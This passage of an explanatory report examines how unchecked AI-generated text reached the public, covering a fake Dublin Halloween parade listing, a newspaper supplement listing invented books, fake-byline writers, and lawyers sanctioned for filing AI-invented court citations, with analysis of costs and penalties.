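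Signs of a money shortage are easier to find here than in Tasmania. Actors and parents, rather than the operator, described rationed sweets, missing equipment and half-paid wages. Poor planning could also explain some of this, and the refunds may have used up the money for wages. Even if Coull was short of money from the start, that would explain the bare warehouse better than the unread script, because reading it would have taken only half an hour of his own time.

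### The Dublin parade that nobody organised

On 31 October 2024, a crowd lined O'Connell Street in Dublin to watch a Halloween parade. Most reports put the crowd in the thousands, although The Journal's *How did hundreds of people end up at a Halloween parade* (2024) gives a lower figure in its title. They came because of a listing on myspirithalloween.com, a site run from Pakistan. The listing ranked high on Google, and people shared it on social media. The crowd disrupted the tram network until police stepped in, according to AFP's *Halloween prank tricks thousands in Dublin*.

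The site's operator, Nazir Ali, told The Irish Times (2024) that one of his team had found details of an earlier parade, assumed it would happen again and more or less copied them from another site. He told Wired, as quoted by The Irish Post (2024), that AI was involved "10 per cent or 20 per cent" and people did the rest. NDTV quotes him as saying that his team asked ChatGPT to write the article and then "optimised" it themselves. *Thousands Tricked By AI Ad to Show Up For Fake Halloween Parade* (Landymore, 2024) includes a conflicting account from a researcher at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, who said the operator had admitted that AI helped with at least 30% of the site's content.

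These statements could all be true. If ChatGPT writes a draft in seconds and a person spends an hour reworking it, the person has done most of the work, but the AI may have written most of the sentences. The percentages don't show where the false parade came from. Indicator, a publication on online deception, suspects a hallucination because the post is formulaic and mixes unrelated events. The European Correspondent's *Spooky season 2.0* considers whether an AI system recycled the previous year's parade or a person assumed it would return and asked AI to write it up. Ali's account fits the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the AI turned a human mistake into a convincing article.

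Ali was much clearer about checking, telling The Irish Times that his team should have double-checked that the parade was happening. That check would have caught the error whether a person or a machine had made it. His writers did edit ChatGPT's text, but they did so to help it rank on Google, where he believed that purely AI-written articles do badly. That editing does not count as review under the European Commission's test, which requires someone to examine the substance.

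Ali relied on outsiders to correct mistakes. He said he would have removed the listing if anyone had told him the parade wasn't happening. But nobody had organised the parade, so there was no organiser to notice the false listing, just as there was no hot-spring owner to correct Tasmania Tours. There was also little time for a correction if, as The Journal reports, the listing dates from 30 October, the day before the supposed parade, although The Irish Times describes the details as circulating for several days. Ali also defended the site's record by saying he had received no reports of mistakes in his earlier Irish listings, but those listings could have contained mistakes that nobody reported to him.

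The site claimed to be based in Illinois, and Landymore describes four apparently fake writer profiles with AI-looking portraits. These details suggest that the site misled readers about who ran it, but they don't show that Ali knew the parade was false. He sold no tickets, and he removed the page once he learned of the mistake. The Independent's *Pakistani website apologises for advertising Halloween parade that never happened* reports that police did not investigate and said "no criminal offences were disclosed".

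Ali didn't say in these interviews that he lacked the money for checks, but his business model gave him a motive to skip them. The site earned its money from Google ads and affiliate links, which can pay as much for a visit to a false listing as to a true one. Most of the loss from an error falls on the people who turn up and the police who send them home. Ali said the site had more than 1,400 articles, and Indicator reports that he also said it had been live for only three months, which is about 15 new articles a day. Checking them all at ten minutes each would have taken about 233 hours and brought in little or no extra advertising money. He was already paying people to rework AI drafts, so he could apparently afford some human time per article, but he used it to improve search rankings, which brought in visitors.

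## How did unchecked AI text get into newspapers and magazines?

Newspapers employ people to check facts, which tour companies and listings sites rarely do. But in May 2025 two large American papers, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer, printed a summer supplement recommending ten books that don't exist. A freelancer had taken the titles from a chatbot, and nobody at the syndication company that distributed his list or at either newspaper looked them up.

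### The "Heat Index" supplement

"Heat Index" was an insert with more than 50 pages of summer tips, including some on lemonade stands and hammocks. It came from King Features, a Hearst company that sells comics, puzzles and columns to newspapers. The Inquirer ran it on Thursday 15 May and the Sun-Times on Sunday 18 May.

The first ten of the fifteen books on the *Sun-Times* reading list were invented and credited to real authors. According to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025), the list opened with *Tidewater Dreams*, a climate novel that Isabel Allende never wrote. CBS News reported that the last five books were real, including *Bonjour Tristesse*, published in 1954. Looking up two titles at random would have given an editor about a 90% chance of finding at least one fake.

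Other articles in the supplement had similar errors. One on hammocks quoted Mark Ellison as a manager at Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Ellison is a real person, but he said in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (Beres and Warzel, 2025) that he had never worked for the park service or communicated with the writer. Another article quoted a food anthropologist at Cornell University who doesn't seem to exist.

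The writer was Marco Buscaglia, a former newspaper editor in Chicago. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up* reports that he began work in February with a March deadline and didn't know which papers would run his work. He considered using Goodreads, a book review site, or calling local bookshops for the book list, but he asked a chatbot instead.

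Buscaglia did his freelance work late at night, after a day job editing and proofreading for the telecoms company AT&T. He told Beres and Warzel that he had sometimes seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words, and that publishers wanted more stories than he could write. At the $30 an hour that the nursery pays its assistant, $15 covers half an hour, which is barely enough time to write 500 words, so any research is unpaid. But he didn't say that King paid him so little, and he blamed himself, saying "No excuses" in 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*.

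He also presented the list as a lapse from his usual habit of checking AI output. The Ellison quote suggests that he checked less reliably than he thought. He was surprised when Beres and Warzel told him about the quote, because he believed he had found a source for it.

Buscaglia said King accepted his first draft without substantive changes. King said that it had a strict policy against using AI to create content and that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of it. It then stopped working with him. The policy could not replace editing, because it depended on freelancers obeying it or admitting that they hadn't. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, found it unclear who at King was supposed to edit the material, and King hasn't explained why nobody caught the errors.

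Checking the supplement at King would have cost the least, since one editor there could have corrected it for every paper that bought it. Kennedy (2025), in *That AI-generated list of fake books was published by a Hearst subsidiary*, argues that King should have edited the supplement thoroughly before sending it out, and doesn't really blame the papers' editors for trusting a respected supplier.

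No editor at the Sun-Times saw the supplement. The circulation department chose it and put it under a Sun-Times banner. Melissa Bell, who runs the paper's non-profit owner, Chicago Public Media, later wrote that the department had trusted King to be as rigorous as her own organisation. Mariotti quotes her in *WHY DID NO ONE AT THE CHICAGO SUN-TIMES READ A FAKE, AI-CREATED*. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* quotes her spokesman, who said the company had historically not reviewed such inserts because it "falsely made the assumption" that King had an editorial process.

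After Bell took over in September 2024, staff asked her whether to keep publishing King's special editions, and she quickly approved them without investigating much. Telander's *What the Sun-Times’ AI blunder says about the future of journalism* quotes her reasoning as "Let's not sacrifice any revenue."

The Inquirer's newsroom did not edit or produce the supplement either, though the paper's name was on the cover, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). The paper had bought comics, puzzles and other material from King for more than 40 years. That history was a good reason to trust King's crosswords but a weaker reason to trust 50 pages of facts and quotations.

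Inserts like this often bypass editors by design. In *journalism dreams*, Bayne describes the trade from her years as an editor at another Chicago paper. The newspaper's business side buys finished pages from a supplier to wrap around adverts, because they cost less than work by unionised staff. The contract often requires the paper to run them unchanged. An editor bound by such a clause couldn't have replaced the fake books, but could have argued for leaving the insert out.

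Readers ended up doing the checking. On the evening of Monday 19 May, a book blogger known as Tina TBR posted a photo of the list and pointed out the fake titles, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. The Inquirer had printed them four days earlier. When Bell saw the photo the next morning, she thought it was an AI-generated joke.

### What the newspapers changed

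The Sun-Times removed the section from its electronic edition and did not charge subscribers for what it had sold as a premium edition. *Sun-Times in AI flap* (Miller, 2025) reports that the paper promised to label licensed material and hold it to the same standards as its own work. A spokesman later told Ragan that a new standards team, with editors from the newsrooms, would review all such material. The Inquirer also removed the supplement and said it was looking for ways to improve its vetting.

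Of these changes, the new review step is the most likely to have stopped the list. A label would have told readers that the Sun-Times newsroom hadn't written it, but they would still have gone looking for the Allende novel. An AI policy would probably have made little difference. The Sun-Times had only a draft policy, but King and the Inquirer both had rules against AI-made content and still let the list through. Ragan also recommends writing the AI rules into supplier contracts.

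A check would have cost little relative to the size of the print run. At $30 an hour, spending 15 minutes on each of the 64 pages in the Sun-Times version would have cost $480, or about one cent for each of the paper's 51,000 paid Sunday copies. The circulation department probably never made this calculation. If it believed that King had already edited the pages, it would have expected very few errors and seen a second check as a waste of money.

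### CNET and Sports Illustrated

Publishers had already received two well-known warnings, both included in Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026), a tracker of AI failures for the trade publication Press Gazette.

In November 2022 the technology site CNET began using an AI tool to draft short explainers about personal finance. It published 77 of them, about 1% of its output over the period. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. After outsiders criticized errors in one article, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41, or 53%. Its editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said only a small number needed substantial correction, while others had minor faults such as transposed numbers. CNET paused the tool and made its AI disclosure more prominent.

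CNET's editors had worked on every one of these articles, yet errors, including wrong numbers, still got through. The corrections don't show how many other errors the editors caught before publication.

Sports Illustrated's case was closer to "Heat Index". In November 2023, the news site Futurism found product reviews on the magazine's website under invented names with AI-generated portraits. The magazine's publisher, Arena Group, had licensed the reviews from a company called AdVon Commerce. Two people told Futurism that AI had written the reviews, but AdVon assured Arena that humans had written and edited all of them. Arena removed the reviews and ended the partnership. It did not publish a count of corrections, and whether AI wrote the text remains disputed.

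Newspapers had similar trouble with outside suppliers before generative AI. According to Axios, the Sun-Times and the Chicago Tribune stopped using articles from Journatic, a company accused of plagiarism and fake bylines, in 2012. AI has since made it much cheaper to produce filler that looks professional.

### The range of later incidents

The October 2026 version of Tobitt's tracker covers several kinds of failure. Some publications left a chatbot's remarks in their text. The Telegraph, for example, printed a suggestion for two extra subheadings in the middle of a story about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Others published invented quotations. The New York Times presented an AI system's summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him, and took more than two weeks to correct the error. Several British national papers ran an AI-altered picture of Thai policemen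 supposedly working undercover in drag.

Claims of review can also be hard to trust. In June 2025 the Belgian publisher of Elle and Marie Claire added notes to its AI-generated articles saying that editors had reviewed them, although one of its executives told the broadcaster VRT that the articles had not had editorial review. Such claims matter more in the EU because the AI Act exempts reviewed text from its labelling rule.

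Some entries in the tracker involve no known factual error. The Wall Street Journal, for instance, defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI, saying the opinion was his own. The tracker includes only cases that somebody noticed and publicised, so it can't show how often AI errors reach print or whether they are becoming more common.

#### The Mississippi Free Press

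On 7 April 2026 the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit outlet, published an opinion column about the gig economy. Kevin Edwards, its opinion editor, saw nothing unusual in the text. He became suspicious only when the author sent an invoice under a different name.

Edwards then tried the social media links in the author's email signature, but they were all dead or nonexistent. He searched for the author's name together with a company on the résumé and found an editor elsewhere who had dealt with the same person but recognized the deception before publishing anything. The author's portrait was AI-generated too. Edwards concluded that AI had written the column, and he replaced it with a note to readers. He also pulled three columns he had planned to run, because he noticed similar signs in them.

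An editor at the outlet read submissions but hadn't established who the author was. He could have checked the links and run the search that exposed the author in a few minutes before publication. Edwards wrote that the mistake was his and said he would now treat new writers with more suspicion. The outlet began work on an AI policy and staff training. He decided against relying on AI-detection software because he considers it unreliable.

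#### Brown Brothers Media

In September 2026, Futurism found that Brown Brothers Media, a network of websites, had laid off dozens of writers at sites it had bought, including VegOut and Space Daily, and had effectively replaced them with generative AI. Articles appeared under invented names, some with invented credentials.

An April 2026 Space Daily article opened with a statement from the AI system that it had all its verified sources and would now write the piece. Anyone who read the first sentence before publication should have noticed this. It is better evidence of missing review than a factual error, which a reviewer can easily miss.

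Justin Brown of the company admitted that some bylines before May 2026 did not name real people, and said this was wrong. The company said human editors now review and approve articles before publication. Futurism found that the company's sites still appeared to publish fully AI-generated work, including personal essays credited to an "editorial team". An editor can't check such an essay against anyone's memory if nobody had the experience it describes. The company reportedly stopped publishing after Futurism's story.

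The invented names were deliberate, so carelessness was only part of the problem. But the company had no reason to want a chatbot's working notes at the top of an article, and an editor who skimmed it would have removed them.

### Cutting review and being deceived

Brown Brothers Media could have prevented its most obvious error by having someone read the article. The Mississippi Free Press did read its column, and editing the prose further might not have helped.

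Editing can even help an impostor. Science magazine published an article by someone posing as the freelance journalist Caroline Williams, apparently using AI. The real Williams later saw the first draft and called it "dry, clunky and badly written", but said that several rounds of editing had made it publishable. The magazine's staff had dealt with the author only by email, and discovered the impersonation three months later, when they saw the real Williams's warnings online. They had found no specific errors by then, but two of the quotations had come from other writers' published stories. The magazine is trying to recover its £1,000 fee.

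Earlier bylines can also help an invented writer get published. The Canadian magazine Policy Options accepted a piece by "Daniel Robson", apparently an AI-generated persona, partly because other Canadian publications had already run his work. Its editor, Les Perreaux, called this a "trust cascade". Each new article made it seem that earlier editors had checked Robson's identity, although they hadn't established who he was.

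The Port St Joe Star, a Florida weekly, relied on a supplier, as the Sun-Times had. Its publisher, David Adlerstein, ran a column about the war with Iran from PeaceVoice, a small think tank that regularly sends the paper articles. He read it and found it thought-provoking, but did not verify the author because he already knew PeaceVoice. OpenAI later traced the byline to an Iranian operation that had placed almost 100 articles under seven false names.

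Some deceptions succeed partly because a publisher skips its own checks. In May 2025, Wired published a story by "Margaux Blanchard", a freelancer who probably didn't exist. The magazine later said that the story had not had a proper fact-check or an edit by a more senior editor, although first-time contributors should generally get both. It remains unclear why staff skipped these checks.

### Do shrinking newsrooms cause these errors?

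Beres and Warzel place "Heat Index" in a local news industry where owners cut costs and the remaining staff have to cut corners. They write that "it stands to reason" that such people would turn to AI, which is a reasonable inference. The Sun-Times had just cut its editorial staff by 20%, according to Axios. Telander, a columnist who took a buyout in April 2025, puts the loss at almost one in five employees.

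The timing makes it hard to blame those departures for the missing check. The paper had a history of printing King's inserts without review, and Bell approved the practice in autumn 2024, months before Telander left. According to Defector, King had also produced a similar summer insert in 2023, with Buscaglia's byline on at least one item. As late as March 2024, Nieman Lab's *What happened when the Chicago Sun-Times freed the news* (2024) reported that the Sun-Times newsroom had grown since the public-media takeover. The columnists who left would not have caught the fake books, because the circulation department didn't send inserts to the newsroom.

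Telander argues instead that the paper's own employees would once have produced the whole section. If so, staff cuts over a longer period could have led to the error by making the paper more dependent on outside material. But an editor can still read an insert that the paper buys, and nobody has shown that the Sun-Times would have made its own 64-page guide in 2025 with a fifth more staff.

The evidence about money is stronger. Bell wrote that the circulation department made its choices to keep the paper's finances as stable as possible, and she approved the inserts for the revenue. A shortage of money could have led to both the buyouts and the inserts without the buyouts causing the error. The shortage better explains why the paper wanted cheap pages than why nobody read them before publication.

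Staffing may have mattered most at King, where an editor should have handled Buscaglia's draft. King has not said how many editors worked on its supplements or whether that number had fallen. Its parent company, Hearst, had revenue of $13 billion in 2024, according to Ragan, so it could have afforded an editor. But the supplement business may have had its own tight budget.

A rival explanation is that nobody cared. Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* quotes the writer Dan Sinker, who extends this to readers because nobody noticed the errors in the Sun-Times for two days. Indifference and cost are hard to separate, because a publisher who expects few people to read a page also expects to lose little if it is wrong, and so has less reason to pay for a check.

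At McClatchy, an American newspaper group, AI may have strained the staff who remained. Its writers must check AI-produced copy against their reporting, which the Columbia Journalism Review calls a new layer of work. The magazine suggests the extra work may be why they missed an error in one article. McClatchy says its journalists had reviewed the article and confirmed it was factual, and that an editor later changed a line because its attribution was unclear. One article is not enough to show that workload was the cause.

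The link between job cuts and unchecked text is clearest at Brown Brothers Media. Its owners chose to replace writers with AI, so this was not a case of a stretched newsroom failing to keep up. The search-marketing agency Clickout Media did something similar after it took over gaming sites including The Escapist. It is believed to have fired up to 20 people, and AI-written stories about casinos then appeared on the sites. Neither case is evidence that a small staff makes errors unavoidable.

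Some small publications have caught what larger ones missed. The Local, in Toronto, exposed a suspicious freelancer whose work The Guardian had published. The Grind, another Toronto magazine, found that several articles for its June 2025 food issue were probably AI-generated. Its editors asked the writers for their sources, received some fake phone numbers and addresses, and delayed the issue. These cases may not be typical, since editors have more reason to publicise a fake they caught than one they printed. But the cases do show that a small newsroom can find time to check if it is willing to publish late.

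## Who files court papers with citations invented by AI, and why did nobody check them?

American lawyers can't choose how much to check in a court filing, as a magazine can before it prints, because whoever signs the filing is responsible for the law it cites. The first prominent case of lawyers filing citations invented by AI was *Mata v. Avianca*, a suit against an airline in the federal court in Manhattan. Two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000. They also had to write to their client and to the six judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions, according to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), a guide from a company that sells legal data.

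One of the lawyers had tried to check *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* by asking ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that it was. Castel still found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they made misleading statements when the court questioned them. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", a line quoted in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

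Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, then added its text to their services with working links, some of which led to other fake cases. Both removed the text within days.

### What a lawyer's signature means

A lawyer who signs a brief certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in law. In *Park v. Kim*, a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at the very least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of, the legal authorities" they rely on. This standard requires a full review before filing, which goes well beyond looking up a case name.

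A lawyer can delegate research and drafting, but not this responsibility. Vaquill cites two appeals court rulings from 2026 that apply this principle to AI. In *Farris*, the court found it inadequate for a lawyer to have staff, rather than an attorney, supervise AI work. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the court held that the breach happens "at the point of signing and filing", so it generally doesn't matter whether a person or a machine invented the case.

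Nobody watches lawyers read the cases they cite, so in practice a missing check is discovered only when someone else looks up a case. Courts have an advantage over newspapers because the other side in a lawsuit has a lawyer with good reason to look for mistakes, while nobody had a similar reason to check a list of hot springs. This safeguard can still fail. Charlotin's public list of such cases includes one from California in May 2026 in which both a lawyer and the judge had relied on invented material. An appeals court reversed the judgment.

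### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the list in April 2025. On 25 May it had 116 cases from 12 countries (Willison, 2025). *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the total at 712 in late December, and Charlotin's page showed 1,522 in late May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported the latest count, 2,334, on 23 November.

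Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use remained an allegation. Besides fake cases, he lists invented quotations and real cases cited for claims they don't support. Lawyers misquoted cases long before AI, so a few entries may be ordinary human errors. Vaquill (2026) downloaded the data in October and found that 321 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers listed the AI tool only as "Implied".

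Many entries record only a warning or an order to explain, not a punishment. The list leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but didn't write about. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented American cases with some 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, a ratio of one in 42,000. That ratio understates the error rate for AI-written briefs, because many lawsuits never produce a brief that cites anything, and many lawyers write theirs without AI. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

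### Do small firms make more of these errors?

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University used Charlotin's list to find out which lawyers were getting caught. She took American court orders issued between June 2023 and 7 October 2025 and kept the 114 cases in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. She then looked up the size of each firm the orders faulted.

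Of the 129 firms and public offices, 65 (50.4%) were lawyers working alone and 51 (39.5%) were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only 11 were larger private firms, though two of them, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, have more than 1,000 lawyers each. Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, for example from a name like "Law Office of Jane Smith". Five lawyers appear more than once, one of them four times, but removing the repeats only lowers the share of practices with 25 or fewer lawyers from 90% to 89%.

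Pfefferkorn's evidence doesn't establish that small firms check less than large ones. She describes the American legal profession as "dominated by small and solo practices" but gives no figures for how much of the country's court work they do. If practices with up to 25 lawyers file 90% of all briefs, their briefs are no more likely than large firms' to contain invented citations. If they file 75%, their briefs are three times as likely to, and if they file 60%, six times.

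The study is good evidence that most lawyers caught filing citations invented by AI work in small practices, but weak evidence that small practices are more careless. A count of firms wouldn't settle whether they are, because a firm with 1,000 lawyers counts the same as a lawyer working alone. A count of lawyers would be better but still imperfect, since many lawyers at large firms draft contracts and never go to court.

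Cost could also help explain two other findings. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defence lawyers in 31%. Many plaintiffs' lawyers earn a fee only if they win, so nobody pays them by the hour to check citations, but Pfefferkorn didn't look at how these lawyers charged. Among the 34 cases that named an AI tool, 18 involved ChatGPT, which is much cheaper than a legal research subscription. But some involved AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, so some of these lawyers had paid for a professional service and still filed invented citations.

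Ample resources haven't always prevented these errors either. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who led his firm's AI committee. The firm had trained over 200 staff and set rules for using the technology. When the lawyer learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate description of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not penalize the firm.

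The federal government has had the same problem. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge in North Carolina went through a government lawyer's citations one by one. The lawyer had cited pages 295 and 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295. Anyone who opened the opinion would have seen the error.

### People without lawyers

Pfefferkorn set aside 160 American cases in which a self-represented litigant, someone without a lawyer, filed the invented citations. That was more than the 114 cases involving lawyers. Self-represented litigants still accounted for more in October 2026, when Vaquill counted 885 American entries for them and 587 for lawyers.

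Cost probably matters more here than anywhere else in the data, though at an earlier stage. Pfefferkorn writes that most Americans can't afford a lawyer. Someone who turns to a free chatbot for that reason could never pay for a reviewer, so they haven't cut one from the pipeline. They may not know that a citation needs checking, or how to judge whether a real case supports their argument. Hicks, writing for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, points out that anyone can look up a case there for free. That helps people catch invented cases, but it is much less useful for real cases that have been misread.

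Some people choose to represent themselves, and the list doesn't record anyone's income, so the 885 entries can't show how many of these litigants would have hired a lawyer if they could have afforded one.

### How lawyers explained themselves

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (September 2025) collected lawyers' explanations, mostly from their written replies to judges. The reporters started from Charlotin's list and pulled the records of dozens of cases.

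The lawyers most often blamed whoever had helped them. A Florida lawyer with little appellate experience was handling an appeal for free and used his own money to pay a freelance paralegal to help draft the brief. He read the draft but not the cases it cited. A lawyer in Hawaii had hired another attorney by the day, and a lawyer in New York had filed a clerk's draft. An Ohio order, *2026 Ohio 965* (2026), concerns a lawyer who accused a prosecutor of inflammatory statements that the prosecutor never made. The lawyer said a staff member had used AI, which invented the quotations.

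Others said they had run out of time. An Indiana lawyer with a busy schedule had three days to file a brief, so he gave it to a paralegal and "did not have time to carefully review" the result. A South Carolina lawyer admitted to "haste and a naïve understanding of the technology". Lawyers in Michigan were assembling about 1,500 pages of exhibits for a midnight deadline when, by their account, the internet connection failed and they slipped up in their usual checks.

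Several lawyers pleaded ignorance. A California lawyer fined $10,000 by an appeals court said he hadn't known that AI often makes up legal sources. A Louisiana lawyer believed she had verified her citations, but she had used an AI-assisted version of Westlaw to do it. Ignorance was easier to believe in 2023 than it is now, and a lawyer in Washington, DC, admitted ignoring advice from Lexis to double-check its citations.

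Most of the other explanations involve illness, grief or computer problems. One New York lawyer cited vertigo and malware. Another, whose husband had recently died, said she couldn't attend to her work as before.

Sometimes work also passed between firms without anyone taking responsibility for checking it, as happened with King Features and the newspapers that bought its summer supplement. *AI in the courts* (Ehrlich, 2025) describes a lawyer who sent an outline containing hallucinated citations to a second firm, which used it in a joint brief. Neither firm checked the citations. When a court-appointed official couldn't find two of the cases, the lawyers thanked him for catching the mistake and removed those two, but left the other false citations in.

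### Which of these explanations are about cost?

Deadlines and heavy caseloads are partly about cost, because a lawyer could take on fewer cases or pay for more help. Using a cheap freelance drafter is also partly about cost. Illness and bereavement are not, but they do more damage in a practice where no colleague can take over. The owner of Tasmania Tours had a similar problem, with nobody to approve posts while he was abroad. Ignorance has little to do with cost.

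Whether cost can explain a missing check also depends on the type of check. If a brief cites 15 cases and a lawyer who bills $300 an hour needs two minutes to confirm that each exists, the lookup takes half an hour, or $150 of billable time. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test in which eight generations of free ChatGPT models answered about 100 legal drafting prompts. GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced, invented 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, and if the errors are independent, a brief with 15 citations has about a 64% chance of containing at least one fake. The lookup pays for itself if filing a brief with fake citations costs the lawyer more than about $235 on average.

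The $150 lookup is probably worth its cost. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a dollar penalty or fee award in 158, with a median of $3,000. A 27% chance of losing $3,000 is an expected loss of about $800, not counting embarrassment and lost clients, and a few very large awards push the true average higher. The lookup would be worthwhile even if courts caught only three fakes in ten. But a lawyer who believes that ChatGPT never invents cases would see it as a waste of money, so ignorance explains a skipped lookup better than cost does.

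Reading cases takes longer than checking that they exist. Reading 15 cases at 20 minutes each takes five hours, or $1,500 of billable time, and a busy lawyer with a three-day deadline may not have five hours. So cost pressure is a more convincing explanation for misdescribing real cases than for citing invented ones.

### Can anyone believe the excuses?

The lawyers were writing to judges who were deciding how to punish them. "I didn't know" and "my assistant did it" both shift the blame, so some lawyers will say them whether or not they are true. No lawyer gains by telling a judge that checking the citations seemed too expensive, so the absence of that explanation from the court records is very weak evidence that lawyers rarely skipped checks because of cost.

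Judges have disbelieved many of these accounts. Ars Technica's *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* found that the most common excuse since 2023 was not knowing that anyone had used AI for the draft, and that judges concluded some lawyers had lied. A Colorado lawyer, Zachariah Crabill, blamed an intern, then admitted six days later that he had used ChatGPT himself. A Nebraska lawyer denied using AI and told the state's supreme court that he had uploaded the wrong draft from a computer that later broke down. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* reports that the justices weren't convinced and referred him for discipline.

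Evidence from before the error came to light is more reliable. William Ghiorso, an Oregon lawyer, had asked a court for several extensions before it learned that his brief cited 15 hallucinated cases, according to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*. The presiding judge accepted that he had long-standing health problems. By contrast, Stephen Brigandi, a California lawyer in another Oregon case, was in hospital from 30 June to 29 July 2025, but the three briefs with fake citations were dated January to May.

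### From a reminder to $110,204

Some lawyers receive no penalty. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon firm that filed two fake citations, promptly admitted it and took steps that satisfied the court. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", although one judge dissented and wanted sanctions. The Hawaii lawyer paid $100. In April 2025 a New York magistrate judge put the usual penalty at $1,500 to $5,000.

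Oregon's Court of Appeals imposes fines of $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. It set these amounts in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (2025), where fabrications in a brief led to a $2,000 fine. At those rates, Ghiorso's brief in another case would have cost him at least $16,500, but the court capped the fine at $10,000.

Brigandi's case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon federal court, produced the largest American penalty on Charlotin's list as of October 2026. Joanne Couvrette was suing two of her brothers over the family winery. She wanted $12 million, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Brigandi had agreed to represent her side for free. Her side's three briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained eight invented quotations.

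After the other side complained, Brigandi filed amended briefs that dropped the fake cases but kept the legal claims they had supported. The judge, Mark Clarke, called this an attempted "coverup". He also found that Couvrette, who had often represented herself in court, had probably used AI to draft the briefs, since nobody had rebutted the evidence that she had. If so, Brigandi, her unpaid lawyer, was the human reviewer.

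Clarke applied the state court's tariff, which came to $15,500, and dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good. In March 2026 he added $94,704.38 for the defendants' legal fees. Brigandi owed 85% of the fees, and Timothy Murphy, the local lawyer Brigandi needed in order to appear in Oregon, owed the rest. Murphy hadn't written or signed the briefs. Clarke held that local counsel don't ordinarily have to verify a colleague's citations but must take a meaningful part in the case, which Murphy had chosen not to do. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a similar Delaware case in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules but fined only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway.

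Clarke added a fee award to the tariff so that lawyers couldn't know the full price of a fake case in advance. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living," he wrote, and a lawyer who knew the price might decide it was worth paying. The award also covers most of the loss to others, because it pays for the time the defendants' lawyers spent dealing with the false briefs. It made up about 86% of the $110,204.38.

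Brigandi still hadn't paid the $15,500 in June 2026, and in July he told the court that he had never used AI. The plaintiffs have appealed.

Courts and regulators can also stop a lawyer from practising. The judges in *Lnu v. Blanche* suspended the lawyers from practising in that court for six months, and said the penalty was severe because of a "repeated failure of candor". Ontario's Law Society Tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

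The Supreme Court of Ohio went further and indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, on 24 November 2026. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Wilson had cited four nonexistent cases in a suit against the city. When a federal judge told her to produce them, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that didn't include them, and she didn't admit using AI until a hearing. The judge fined her $7,500. She agreed to pay $250 a month but hadn't made any payments by March 2026.

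The fake cases were only part of the reason for her suspension. The disciplinary complaint covered five client matters, and a couple had won $625,000 from her for malpractice after she neglected their roofing dispute. Her suspension therefore can't show how severely an otherwise careful lawyer would have been punished for four fake citations alone.

### Have the penalties reduced the number of cases?

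Charlotin counts 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. The fall came after the record Oregon penalty in March, but recent quarters always look low at first because Charlotin finds many decisions late. Subtracting the 2026 cases from his total leaves 944 from earlier years, about a third more than the 712 he had found by the end of December 2025. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

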